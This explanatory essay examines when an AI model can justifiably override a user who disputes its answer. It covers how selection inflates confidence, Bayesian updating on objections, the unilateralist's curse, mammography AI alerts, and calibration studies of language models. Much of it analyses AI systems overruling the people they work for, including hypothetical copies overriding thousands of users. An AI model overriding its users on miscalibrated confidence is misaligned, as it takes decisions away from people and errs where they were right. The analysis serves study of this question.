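At the 90% threshold, the AI overrides users in 6% of disputes. Its confidence in those cases averages about 94%, but it is right in only about 78% of them. Its real chance of being right exceeds 90% in only 1.4% of all disputes and in only about one in seven of its overrides.

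This happens because true differences and noise contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average only half of an estimate's distance from 0 is real. If the AI reports exactly 90%, its estimated log-odds are 2.20, but the true log-odds average 1.10, which corresponds to 75%. The true values also vary around that average, which lowers the share of right answers to 73%.

The same halving explains the last column. At high confidence, raising the reported log-odds by one unit divides the implied error rate by almost e, or about 2.7. The true log-odds rise by only half a unit, so the actual error rate falls much more slowly. The actual rate is roughly the square root of the implied rate. For example, the square root of 0.7% is about 8%, close to the actual 9%. A stricter threshold makes overrides safer, but it also makes the stated confidence a less reliable measure of their safety.

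When a wrong override is nine times as bad as a wrong deferral, overriding should become worthwhile at 90% confidence. But 22% of the overrides here are wrong, so the average override has an expected loss of 9 × 0.22, or about 2.0, compared with 0.78 for deferring in the same disputes. The AI would do better to defer in every dispute than to follow this rule. It would need to report about 99% confidence to have a real 90% chance of being right.

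These results depend on the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between disputes. In the example it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the true log-odds had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, with the same noise, the ratio would be 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. At a 90% threshold, the implied error rate would then be about 4.5% and the actual rate about 10%. The AI really would be very likely to be right in more disputes, so a smaller share of the cases that pass the threshold would pass because of noise.

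The inflation affects only the estimate used for the selection. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if someone chooses with one unbiased estimate and then predicts the result with a second, independent one, the selection does not bias the second. In the example, the estimates that pass the 90% threshold have average log-odds of 2.81. A second estimate of the same disputes, with independent noise, would average 1.40, which is also the average of the true values. If the noise is not independent, as when the AI misreads the contract the same way both times, the second estimate will repeat the error.

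### When some estimates are noisier than others

So far, every estimate in the example has had the same amount of noise, but an AI can probably judge its own reliability better on familiar topics. Suppose half its disputes are on familiar topics, where the noise in its log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are on unfamiliar ones, where the standard deviation is 2. The true log-odds have the same distribution as before on both, so the AI is equally good at both kinds of topic and is only better at telling when it is right on the familiar ones.

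| At a 90% threshold | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disputes that pass | 2.5% | 16% |
| Share of all overrides | 13% | 87% |
| Average stated confidence | 93% | 95% |
| Actually right | 88% | 64% |

Under this rule, 87% of the AI's overrides are on the topics where its confidence is least reliable, even though the rule was meant to restrict overrides to cases in which the AI is very sure. More than a third of its overrides on these topics are wrong, yet it reports slightly higher confidence in them than in its overrides on other topics. Across both kinds of topic, about two thirds of its overrides are right.

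Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% helps little. Almost no dispute on a familiar topic then passes, because the noise there is too small to produce such a high estimate and the true log-odds are almost never that high. Unfamiliar topics account for about 99.9% of the remaining overrides, and the AI is right in about 72% of these, although its confidence is above 99%. With equal noise, the same change in threshold raised the share of right answers from 78% to 91%.

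Unequal noise also changes which of two answers the AI should trust more. When all estimates are equally noisy, the right correction multiplies every estimated log-odds by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With a factor of one half, estimates of 3.0 and 2.5 become 1.5 and 1.25, both below the threshold of 2.20.

With unequal noise, the factor is 0.8 on familiar topics and 0.2 on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the AI reports 97% on an unfamiliar topic and 92% on a familiar one. Multiplying by these factors reduces its estimated log-odds from 3.5 to 0.7 on the unfamiliar topic and from 2.5 to 2.0 on the familiar one. The real chance of being right is then about 65% on the unfamiliar topic and 87% on the familiar one, so the AI was more confident in the answer that was less likely to be right. An AI could make this correction only if it knew roughly how noisy its estimates were on each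 topic, which may be hard to judge on an unfamiliar one.

### Overconfident and underconfident at the same time

Psychologists studying human judgment encountered the difference between unbiased and calibrated estimates. Studies that started from probabilities the experimenters knew usually found that people's reports were too cautious, while studies that started from the reports and checked how often they were right usually found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data, depending on which variable they grouped by. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people judge accurately but report their estimates with random error.

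The worked example shows the same reversal. When the AI's real chance of being right is 90%, its reports average about 87%, so it looks underconfident. This is because the noise averages zero in log-odds, and near the top of the probability scale an upward error in log-odds raises the probability less than an equal downward error lowers it. But among all the disputes in which the AI reports 90%, it is right in 73%, so it looks overconfident.

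Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe how random error distorts a calibration curve, a graph of accuracy against stated confidence. In the quizzes they studied, people chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Random error in the ratings tilts the curve around a point near 75%. Even if their underlying judgments are unbiased, people are right more than 50% of the time when they report 50% confidence and less than 100% of the time when they report 100%. The curve predicted by a model of such errors typically differed by 3 percentage points from the curve for almost 40,000 answers collected in the researchers' laboratory. From this and a review of other studies, they concluded that there was very little evidence of overconfidence in how people process general-knowledge questions.

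The cause of overconfidence makes no difference to a user whom an AI has wrongly overruled, but it affects how researchers should read a test. If an AI is right in only 78% of answers given more than 90% confidence, it may generally overstate its confidence, or its estimates may just be noisy. Subtracting a fixed amount from every report would suit a general tendency to overstate. With noise, the same subtraction would make the low reports worse, because those are already too low. In the worked example, an AI that reports 10% is right 27% of the time. An override rule depends only on the reported confidence, so researchers have to measure accuracy among disputes with the same reported confidence. If they group answers by real difficulty instead, an AI can look cautious and still be overconfident in every dispute where it overrides the user.

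## What the user's disagreement says about the AI's confidence

An AI can override a user only if it is confident in its answer and the user disagrees. If the AI is calibrated across all questions, it is still calibrated on the answers it is confident in, but it is usually overconfident on the ones users dispute. Users who know anything about the subject are more likely to object to a wrong answer than to a right one, so the AI is wrong more often when they disagree.

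### How far a disagreement should lower confidence

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so its confidence is calibrated. The user is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would on average be:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 |

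The AI and the user disagree on 140 questions, and the AI is right on 95 of those, or 68%. When they agree, the AI is right 99.4% of the time. A test on all 1,000 questions would show no problem with the AI's confidence, although almost a third of its overrides would be wrong.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If the AI is right with probability a and the user with probability u, then

P(AI right | dispute) = a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + (1 − a)u].

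The rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The AI's odds in a dispute are its original odds divided by the user's. If the AI is 95% reliable and the user is 90% reliable, their odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the AI's odds in a dispute are 19 to 9, which is a 68% chance of being right. Against a user who is right only 60% of the time, the AI is still right in 93% of disputes. A user who is guessing has odds of 1 to 1, so their objection leaves the AI's odds unchanged, while an objection from a user as reliable as the AI brings the AI's chance of being right to 50%.

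If a wrong override is nine times as bad as a wrong deferral, the AI needs a 90% chance of being right after taking the user's objection into account. To override a user who is right 60% of the time, it needs 93.1% confidence before the objection. For a user who is right 90% of the time, it needs 98.8%. An AI that applies one threshold to its initial confidence for every user will be wrong most often when it overrides the most reliable users.

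Noise in the confidence estimate further lowers the AI's accuracy in disputes. Suppose that, because of noise, answers the AI gives with 95% confidence are right only 90% of the time. The AI is then right in only half of its disputes with the 90% reliable user.

### Changing the assumptions

The AI's and the user's errors may not be independent, since both can get a misleading question wrong. In the table, the AI's reliability stays at 95% and the user's at 90%, while how often both are wrong varies.

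| Both wrong | Share of questions disputed | AI right in disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15% | 67% |
| 0.5% of questions (independent errors) | 14% | 68% |
| 2% | 11% | 73% |
| 4% | 7% | 86% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% |

When the user and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, so shared errors raise the share of disputes in which the AI is right. In the last row, the user makes every mistake the AI makes, so the AI is right in every dispute. If they never make the same mistake, the AI's share falls only to 67%. The independence assumption therefore understates how often the AI is right in disputes if both tend to get the same difficult questions wrong.

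A user's objection is stronger evidence against the AI when users object selectively. Suppose the AI and its users disagree in 140 cases, and the AI is right in 95 of them. Users always object when they are right, but when they are mistaken they feel unsure and let the AI's answer stand four times out of five. They then object in all 45 cases where the AI is wrong but only 19 where it is right, so the AI is right in 30% of the disputes. A shop owner who insists on their markup formula after hearing the AI's explanation may be such a user, because someone without a reason might have given in.

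When a question has many possible answers, the AI and the user can disagree and both be wrong. With the original reliabilities, and assuming the two never give the same wrong answer, the AI is right in 66% of disputes, the user in 31% and neither in 3%.

An AI rarely knows how reliable a user is. If it estimates this from the conversation, the estimate will contain errors, and the AI will override more often when it underestimates the user. The satisficer's curse then applies to the AI's estimate of the user's reliability as well as to its confidence in its own answer.

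### The unilateralist's curse

An AI that disagrees with its user is like the winner of an auction, who learns that every rival bid less and so probably valued the item less. The AI's task is easier because it can read the user's objection before it acts. But the objection comes from only one person, so it is usually weaker evidence than winning against many rivals.

The problem grows when several parties can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that spraying would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

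In their model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. The action has a true value V, and each agent's estimate is V plus an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is negative, each agent acts by mistake with some probability p, and the probability that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If V is below zero by one standard deviation of the noise, a single agent acts by mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens even if no agent is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

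The same thing happens in reverse when each agent can block an action. Suppose a doctor's correct drug order passes through five AI systems, each of which would mistakenly cancel it 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one system cancels the order. A hospital might add each system to make treatment safer and still block too many good orders.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that agents in this position should act alone less often, by enough to remove the excess that the curse would otherwise cause. They describe several ways to do this, including sharing information and having each agent estimate what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. When the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the second method raises the best threshold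 from 0 for one agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

Agents can also keep their beliefs and defer only in their actions, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote or imagine the result of one. In the paper's five-agent model, deciding by majority vote does almost as well as deciding with knowledge of the true value. Chat assistants that voice an objection but do the task the user's way follow a similar rule.

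### Objections to the principle of conformity

History offers many examples of people who were right to act alone. In the 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conceded that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument. The 2016 version drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed it. Both versions suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that people may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action.

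An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples of people whose lone action was beneficial. When an action is dangerous, the essay recommends arguing about the specific harm. One reader replied that people should think independently but act together, which is close to the paper's suggestion of deferring only in action.

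In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch them. Armstrong worries more about rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

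These replies suggest that the case for deferring depends on what happens after an override. If an assistant changes a formula in a draft that an accountant will check, a mistake may waste a few minutes. If it changes the amount of a payment that goes out immediately, people may not catch the error in time. The case also depends on how deferential the AI already is. If training has made an assistant give in too easily, telling it to defer more could make its decisions worse.

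### When copies of one model count as many actors

A company may run thousands of copies of one model. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, discusses whether all the copies of a model's weights are one agent, and notes that an agent may also consist of its memory and context. The unilateralist's curse depends mainly on how often the copies make the same mistakes. If their errors are always identical, ten copies are no more likely to act wrongly than one.

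Partial correlation leaves much of the problem in place. The table applies the model above to ten agents considering an action whose true value is one standard deviation below zero.

| Correlation between the agents' errors | Chance that at least one of ten acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 1 | 16% |

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the usual formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are equivalent to, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Ten votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. But the formula applies to averages and votes, not to situations in which any one agent can act alone. In those situations, ten agents with the same correlation are as likely to produce a wrong action as four or five independent ones. So ten copies of an AI can be nearly useless as a second opinion and still be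 more likely than one copy to produce a wrong action.

Language models' errors are substantially correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models that grade other models' answers, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models.

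Shared errors limit how much an AI can learn by consulting other AIs about a dispute. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

There is less evidence about identical copies. Nitarach ran the same model several times on mathematics problems and reported negative correlations, but these can't show whether the copies share errors. Negative correlations would make the copies more varied than independent agents, but the paper's formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts with mixed results on one problem, whatever the votes.

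The unilateralist's curse applies when many copies of an AI can take the same action. If each copy instead handles a different user's dispute, the main danger is that they all make the same mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of such shared failures if a few similar models power most AI agents. A model that has learned the wrong definition of markup might override thousands of shop owners in the same week, and each would see only one confident assistant.

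### Disputes in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides data on cases where a confident AI disagrees with a skilled person. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system that decides only the cases in which it is confident and leaves the rest to a radiologist. They tested it on 82,851 past examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data.

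| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI on confident cases, radiologist on the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologists overall, but letting it decide the cases it was confident about improved the results. The AI's decision changes the result only when it differs from the radiologist's, so the AI must have corrected more mistakes than it introduced in those disagreements. This is evidence that a threshold rule can work, although the company that makes the AI funded the study. The data also left out cancers that screening had missed, so the simulation couldn't credit the AI for finding any of those.

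Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) then studied the system in use at 12 German sites in PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. With its "safety net", the radiologist first reads the scan without seeing whether the AI finds it highly suspicious. If the radiologist judges the scan normal but the AI's score is above a high threshold, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert, so the AI never overrides the radiologist.

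| Among 260,739 women screened with AI support | Number |
|---|---|
| AI score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because a radiologist had read the scan as normal | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Women called back for more tests as a result | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

About 9% of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis, so an AI that called back every one of these women would have been wrong much more often than right, unless many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also cancers. The outcomes of the rejected alerts were not yet known, and some may well have been cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, 8.1% of the cancers that appeared between screenings were in women whose previous screening had scored in the AI's top 1%.

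A 9% success rate can still justify an alert, because a second look takes so little time. By the threshold formula, with W as the harm from a needless look and M as the harm from missing a cancer, the alert is worthwhile if M is more than about ten times W. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans, compared with 30 on scans for which the AI made no confident prediction. If each alert took an extra minute, they spent about 11 extra minutes per cancer found. The greater harm is to the 337 women who were called back but did not have cancer, and to women treated for tumors that would never have harmed them. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were at an early stage that doesn't always progress.

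Radiologists also disagreed with the AI in the other direction. They sent 8,032 scans that the AI had labeled normal to a group of colleagues for discussion, and found 20 cancers among them. Based on the cancers found in the study, the AI's label was right in more than 99% of these disputes. But an AI that used its confidence to cancel these discussions would have missed all 20 cancers.

In the study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women when they used the AI. They chose when to use it, so the two groups differed and Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for this statistically. The comparison covers both the AI's normal labels and the safety net.

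### Whether confidence already allows for disagreement

An AI might not need a separate correction for the user's objection if its confidence were already low on questions that people dispute. Yadav (2026) tested this in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, using a cheap commercial model that estimates whether online comments are toxic. The data were 142,658 comments, each labeled with the fraction of human raters who called it toxic. The sample overrepresented comments that divided the raters.

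The model's confidence had a rank correlation of −0.04 with human disagreement, so it was about as confident on disputed comments as on clear ones. On a more typical sample of comments, when it gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters agreed. A confidence threshold would do little to stop such a model from acting on disputed comments. Much of the disagreement was over sarcasm and coded insults, where there may be no right answer.

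Specialized toxicity classifiers, some trained on the same collection of comments, did better than the general model and were less confident when people disagreed. Yadav also asked the general model about six kinds of toxicity separately and measured how uncertain it was about each. This raised the correlation with disagreement to 0.60, but the advantage disappeared on comments from another platform. Disagreement was also a poor guide to which comments the model should pass to a human to reduce serious mistakes, because having a human review a comment that divided people evenly brought little benefit.

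An AI could instead lower its confidence after the user objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether language models do this correctly. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded the probability it gave its answer. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or no visible answer. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy. In half the trials, they hid the tested model's original answer from it.

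Under the odds rule above, a model should change its answer only if the adviser's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in that answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much more readily when its original answer was hidden.

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
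| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is guessing, yet its disagreement made the model abandon most answers that the model held with less than 77% confidence. Averaged over all the stated accuracies, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice had close to the right effect.

The model switched answers in 39% of the trials with opposing advice when it could see its original answer, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even without any advice, which partly hid its overreaction to opposing advice. Together, these effects left it slightly overconfident, by about 9 percentage points. An assistant in a chat can normally see what it said earlier, so this version of the experiment is closer to a real dispute. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies,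 but these are older models, and newer ones may respond differently. Unlike the advice in the experiment, a user's disagreement also doesn't come with a stated accuracy.

Given these experiments, it is risky to treat a model's confidence after an objection as the correct probability for a dispute, or to apply the odds rule to that confidence. The model has already reacted to the objection, perhaps too strongly, so dividing by the user's odds would count the objection twice. The rule applies to the confidence the model had before the user objected.

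## Measured overconfidence after selection, and recalibration on the selected cases

Most figures so far for how much selection inflates confidence come from invented examples. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the inflation in language models and tested a correction that recalibrates confidence on the answers left after selection.

StartLux makes decision models, which are language models that pick one of several preset options and report a confidence instead of writing an answer. According to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026), more than a quarter of the AI requests through one commercial routing service in October went to such models. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of 28 early papers, found that the models' calibration varies with the task. Software uses the reported confidence to decide whether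 to act, ask a stronger model or call in a person, much as an override rule would.

### Picking the best of 32 answers

The main experiment used best-of-N selection. A generator model writes N solutions to the same problem, and a verifier model estimates the probability that each is right. The system keeps the solution with the highest estimate and reports that estimate as its confidence.

Zhuang and colleagues tested nine verifiers on arithmetic and reasoning problems with known answers. Three were their own models, two were decision models from other developers and four were chat models. When their 9-billion-parameter verifier gave individual solutions 80–90% confidence, 92% of them were right. When it picked the best of 32 solutions, only 78% of the winners in that confidence range were right. The verifier had been slightly underconfident about individual solutions, and selection made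 it overconfident.

A difference this large can reverse the decision to override. With a threshold of 80%, for example, an AI should override the user if its accuracy is 92% but defer if it is 78%.

These figures compare answers with the same confidence, so they don't show that selection makes answers worse overall. Selection can raise or lower overall accuracy. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, ran a smaller best-of-N experiment on two models with about 4 billion parameters. With one model, selecting by a probe's score raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points as the number of candidates grew to 32. With the other, accuracy was highest with two candidates and then fell by 3.3 points.

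Calibrating a verifier on individual answers doesn't prevent overconfidence about the answers that are selected. After Zhuang and colleagues calibrated verifiers this way, confidence in the answers selected from 16 candidates was still too high in 111 of 113 generator-verifier pairs. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

They also used labelled individual answers to find a confidence threshold above which a statistical test indicated that no more than 5% of answers were wrong. When they applied that threshold to answers selected from 16 candidates, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations. The error rate exceeded 5% in none of them when the threshold was set using selected answers instead.

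The next table gives the error rates among accepted answers for the company's own verifiers on datasets the models had not seen in training. The target was again 5%.

| Verifier size (parameters) | Best of 32, threshold set on individual answers | Best of 256, threshold set on individual answers | Best of 256, threshold set on selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 10.1% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
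| 9 billion | 9.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| 27 billion | 7.6% | 7.8% | 3.7% |

The largest verifier exceeded the target by the smallest margin, but three models from one family are too few to show that the problem shrinks as models get larger.

### Why more candidates make the same confidence less reliable

Zhuang and colleagues explain the result with a theorem (Proposition 1). Suppose the best of 32 solutions scores only 0.85. On an easy problem, at least one of the 32 would probably have scored higher. The low winning score therefore suggests that the problem is hard, and answers to hard problems are more often wrong, even at the same score.

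To put this in symbols, let θ be how easy a problem is and h(θ) how common problems of that easiness are. For such a problem, let f(s | θ) be the probability density of a candidate's score at s, and F(s | θ) the probability that a candidate scores below s. Finally, let m(s | θ) be the chance that a candidate with score s is right. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Candidates for the same problem are independent once θ is fixed.
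- At any given score, answers to easier problems are at least as likely to be right, so m(s | θ) never falls as θ rises.
- Easier problems tend to get higher scores, so F(s | θ) never rises as θ rises.

For the winning score to be s, one candidate must score s and the other N − 1 must score less. Among problems whose winner scores s, those of easiness θ therefore have a weight proportional to

h(θ) × f(s | θ) × F(s | θ)ᴺ⁻¹.

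Each extra candidate multiplies the weight by F(s | θ), which is smallest for the easiest problems. The weights shift towards harder problems, so the winner's accuracy at score s, written a_N(s), can only fall or stay the same:

a₁(s) ≥ a₂(s) ≥ a₃(s) ≥ …

If the verifier is calibrated on individual answers, a₁(s) = s, and selected answers are right at most as often as their scores imply.

For example, suppose half of the solutions scoring 0.85 come from easy problems, where they are right 95% of the time, and half come from hard problems, where they are right 75% of the time. Together they are right 85% of the time, so the score is calibrated. Suppose also that 60% of all solutions to easy problems score below 0.85, compared with 90% of all solutions to hard ones.

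| Candidates | Winners at 0.85 that come from easy problems | Winners at 0.85 that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85% |
| 2 | 40% | 83% |
| 4 | 23% | 80% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 75% |

With 16 candidates, almost every winner at 0.85 comes from a hard problem. Adding more candidates can't push accuracy below 75%, which is the accuracy on hard problems.

If all problems were equally hard, F would be the same for each and extra candidates would make no difference. Similarly, Senn's simulated drugs needed no extra correction because their true effects were independent. Solutions to the same problem are not independent, because they share its difficulty.

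Zhuang and colleagues checked whether difficulty matters in this way, using the average score of the competing candidates as a rough measure of how easy each problem was. Among answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier gave 80–90% confidence, 75.6% were right when the competitors' average score was low, 93.4% when it was in the middle and 98.3% when it was high. This fits the assumption about m(s | θ).

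### Disputes resemble routing more than best-of-N

Proposition 1 predicts no loss of accuracy when N = 1. It applies to an assistant that drafts ten objections and argues for the strongest, but not to one that gives a single answer and then faces an objection. Zhuang and colleagues' results on routing are closer to the second case.

Some StartLux models answer a question immediately and keep the answer if their confidence is at least 90%. Otherwise they reason in writing and then answer again. Among questions with the same final reported confidence, 11 of 12 models were less accurate on those sent to the reasoning step than on those answered immediately. A low first confidence is a sign that a question is difficult, and the confidence reported after reasoning doesn't fully reflect that difficulty.

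A user's objection is also evidence, and the AI's original confidence doesn't take it into account. That is why the AI in the earlier example of 1,000 questions could be calibrated at 95% overall but right in only 68% of disputes.

Routing can also have the opposite effect. On tasks that need several steps of calculation, low initial confidence may pick out the questthat reasoning helps most. Similarly, an AI can be more accurate than usual in disputes if the user tends to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes don't lead to disputes. The size and direction of the correction therefore have to be estimated from data on disputes.

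An acceptable error rate over all answers can hide a bad one in disputes. Zhuang and colleagues' Proposition 3 writes the overall error rate as an average of the rates on each route, weighted by the share of accepted answers that each route supplies. Suppose 5% of all the answers above a threshold are wrong. If users agree with 90% of those answers, and 1% of the agreed answers are wrong, then the error rate on the disputed 10% is

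(0.05 − 0.9 × 0.01)/0.1 = 41%.

The researchers found a real case of this with their 4-billion-parameter model on difficult decisions in Chinese. They used a threshold meant to limit errors to 5%, but about 28% of the accepted answers from the reasoning step were wrong. When they set a separate threshold for each route, no answers from the reasoning step passed, and the system's overall error rate was 4.6%.

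### Recalibrating on the answers that remain

Calibrated confidence survives a threshold when selection depends only on that confidence. Proposition 4 extends this to selection that uses other information. Let q be the confidence, let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let T be everything besides q that determines whether the system returns the answer. Suppose

P(Z = 1 | q, T) = q,

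so that answers with confidence q are right a fraction q of the time for every value of T. Let R be the event that the system returns the answer. Since q and T determine R, the returned answers with confidence q are a mixture of groups that are each right a fraction q of the time. The mixture is right equally often:

P(Z = 1 | q, R) = E[P(Z = 1 | q, T) | q, R] = q.

The earlier AI, which reported 92% confidence on both billing and medication questions, did not meet this condition. If it had reported its real accuracy on each topic, a company could have allowed overrides on either topic and the reported confidence would still have matched the AI's accuracy.

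"Policy-aware calibration" is Zhuang and colleagues' name for their attempt to meet this condition approximately. It leaves the models unchanged and works as follows:

1. Run the whole selection rule on problems with known answers, exactly as it will run in use.
2. For each answer the rule returns, record its confidence, the information used in the selection and whether the answer is right.
3. Fit a map that converts the confidence and the selection information into a probability of being right.
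4. Replace the reported confidence with this probability when the system is in use.

For best-of-N, the selection information is the number of candidates and their average score. The researchers combined these with the winner's confidence in a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the winner is right. They then adjusted that estimate with isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never falls. For routing, they grouped answers by the model's initial confidence and fitted a separate curve to each group.

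The table shows confidence minus accuracy in percentage points for several groups of tests. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Selection | Calibrated on individual answers | Calibrated on selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 to 32 | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Low-confidence questions sent to reasoning | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Low-confidence questions sent to a larger model | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
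| Best-of-N followed by reasoning | +2.1 to +7.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |
| An outside system that passes uncertain decisions to a slower model | −10.7 to +18.1 | −7.4 to +4.4 |

The researchers ran four kinds of selection themselves, in 184 settings. Across those settings, the gaps shrank from a range of −11.7 to +20.5 points to a range of −2.7 to +2.1 points. The gaps remained larger in the outside system, in which AI models play the video game Doom.

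The correction also worked less well on new material. When the researchers fitted maps on one collection of problems and applied them to unseen datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. With a gap of that size, a system that reports 95% confidence is wrong about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

Balaji found a more severe failure when he applied thresholds set on school mathematics to other question sets. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded its limit in 40 of the 45 tests where the new task's overall error rate was above that limit, and in none of the 27 where it was below. Typically, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers to the new task, so the threshold barely reduced it.

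A verifier can also use the selection information directly. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that processes all the candidates together before scoring any of them. With 64 candidates per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was about half that of a probe that scored each candidate alone. It was also better calibrated on the answers it selected. A version of the same design given only one candidate did no better than the probe, so the improvement came from access to the other candidates. This supports Proposition 4, although the benefit was clear only with about 16 or more candidates.

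Recalibration can leave very few answers above the threshold. In Balaji's best-of-32 experiment, when thresholds were set on unselected answers, the error rate exceeded its limit in three of four combinations of model and confidence measure, by 12% to 52% of the limit. Setting the thresholds on selected answers brought the error rate back within the limit, but in three of the four combinations the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Balaji had only 74 labelled problems for one model and 122 for the other, and most random splits of the data produced no usable threshold.

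### How far this applies to overrides

The evidence that selection inflates confidence is stronger than the evidence that recalibration fixes it. StartLux built its own verifiers and ran the tests, so it has a commercial interest in the correction working. It has less reason to exaggerate the overconfidence, which also appeared with other developers' models and in Balaji's independent experiment. Most of the work used models with public weights, so other researchers can repeat it.

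The StartLux models have at most 27 billion parameters, and the strongest current assistants may be much better calibrated. Proposition 1 applies to models of any size, but the strength of the effect depends on how much more the candidates' scores together reveal about a problem's difficulty than the winning score alone. The 92% and 78% figures are therefore a poor guide to another assistant's error rates.

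The bigger difference is that the candidates in these experiments competed with one another, and no user objected to any of them. A user may know something that none of the candidates contain, such as why the accountant uses an unusual definition of markup, and the average score of 32 solutions can't reveal it. So the experiments support the general method of calibrating on the cases where the rule will act, but they don't supply a correction that a company could apply to disputes.

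### A version for disputes

To adapt the method, a company would first run its assistant without letting it override anyone. For each dispute, it would record the assistant's answer and its confidence before the objection, the user's answer, and anything else the override rule will use, which might include the topic, how sure the user seems, and how many answers the assistant drafted.

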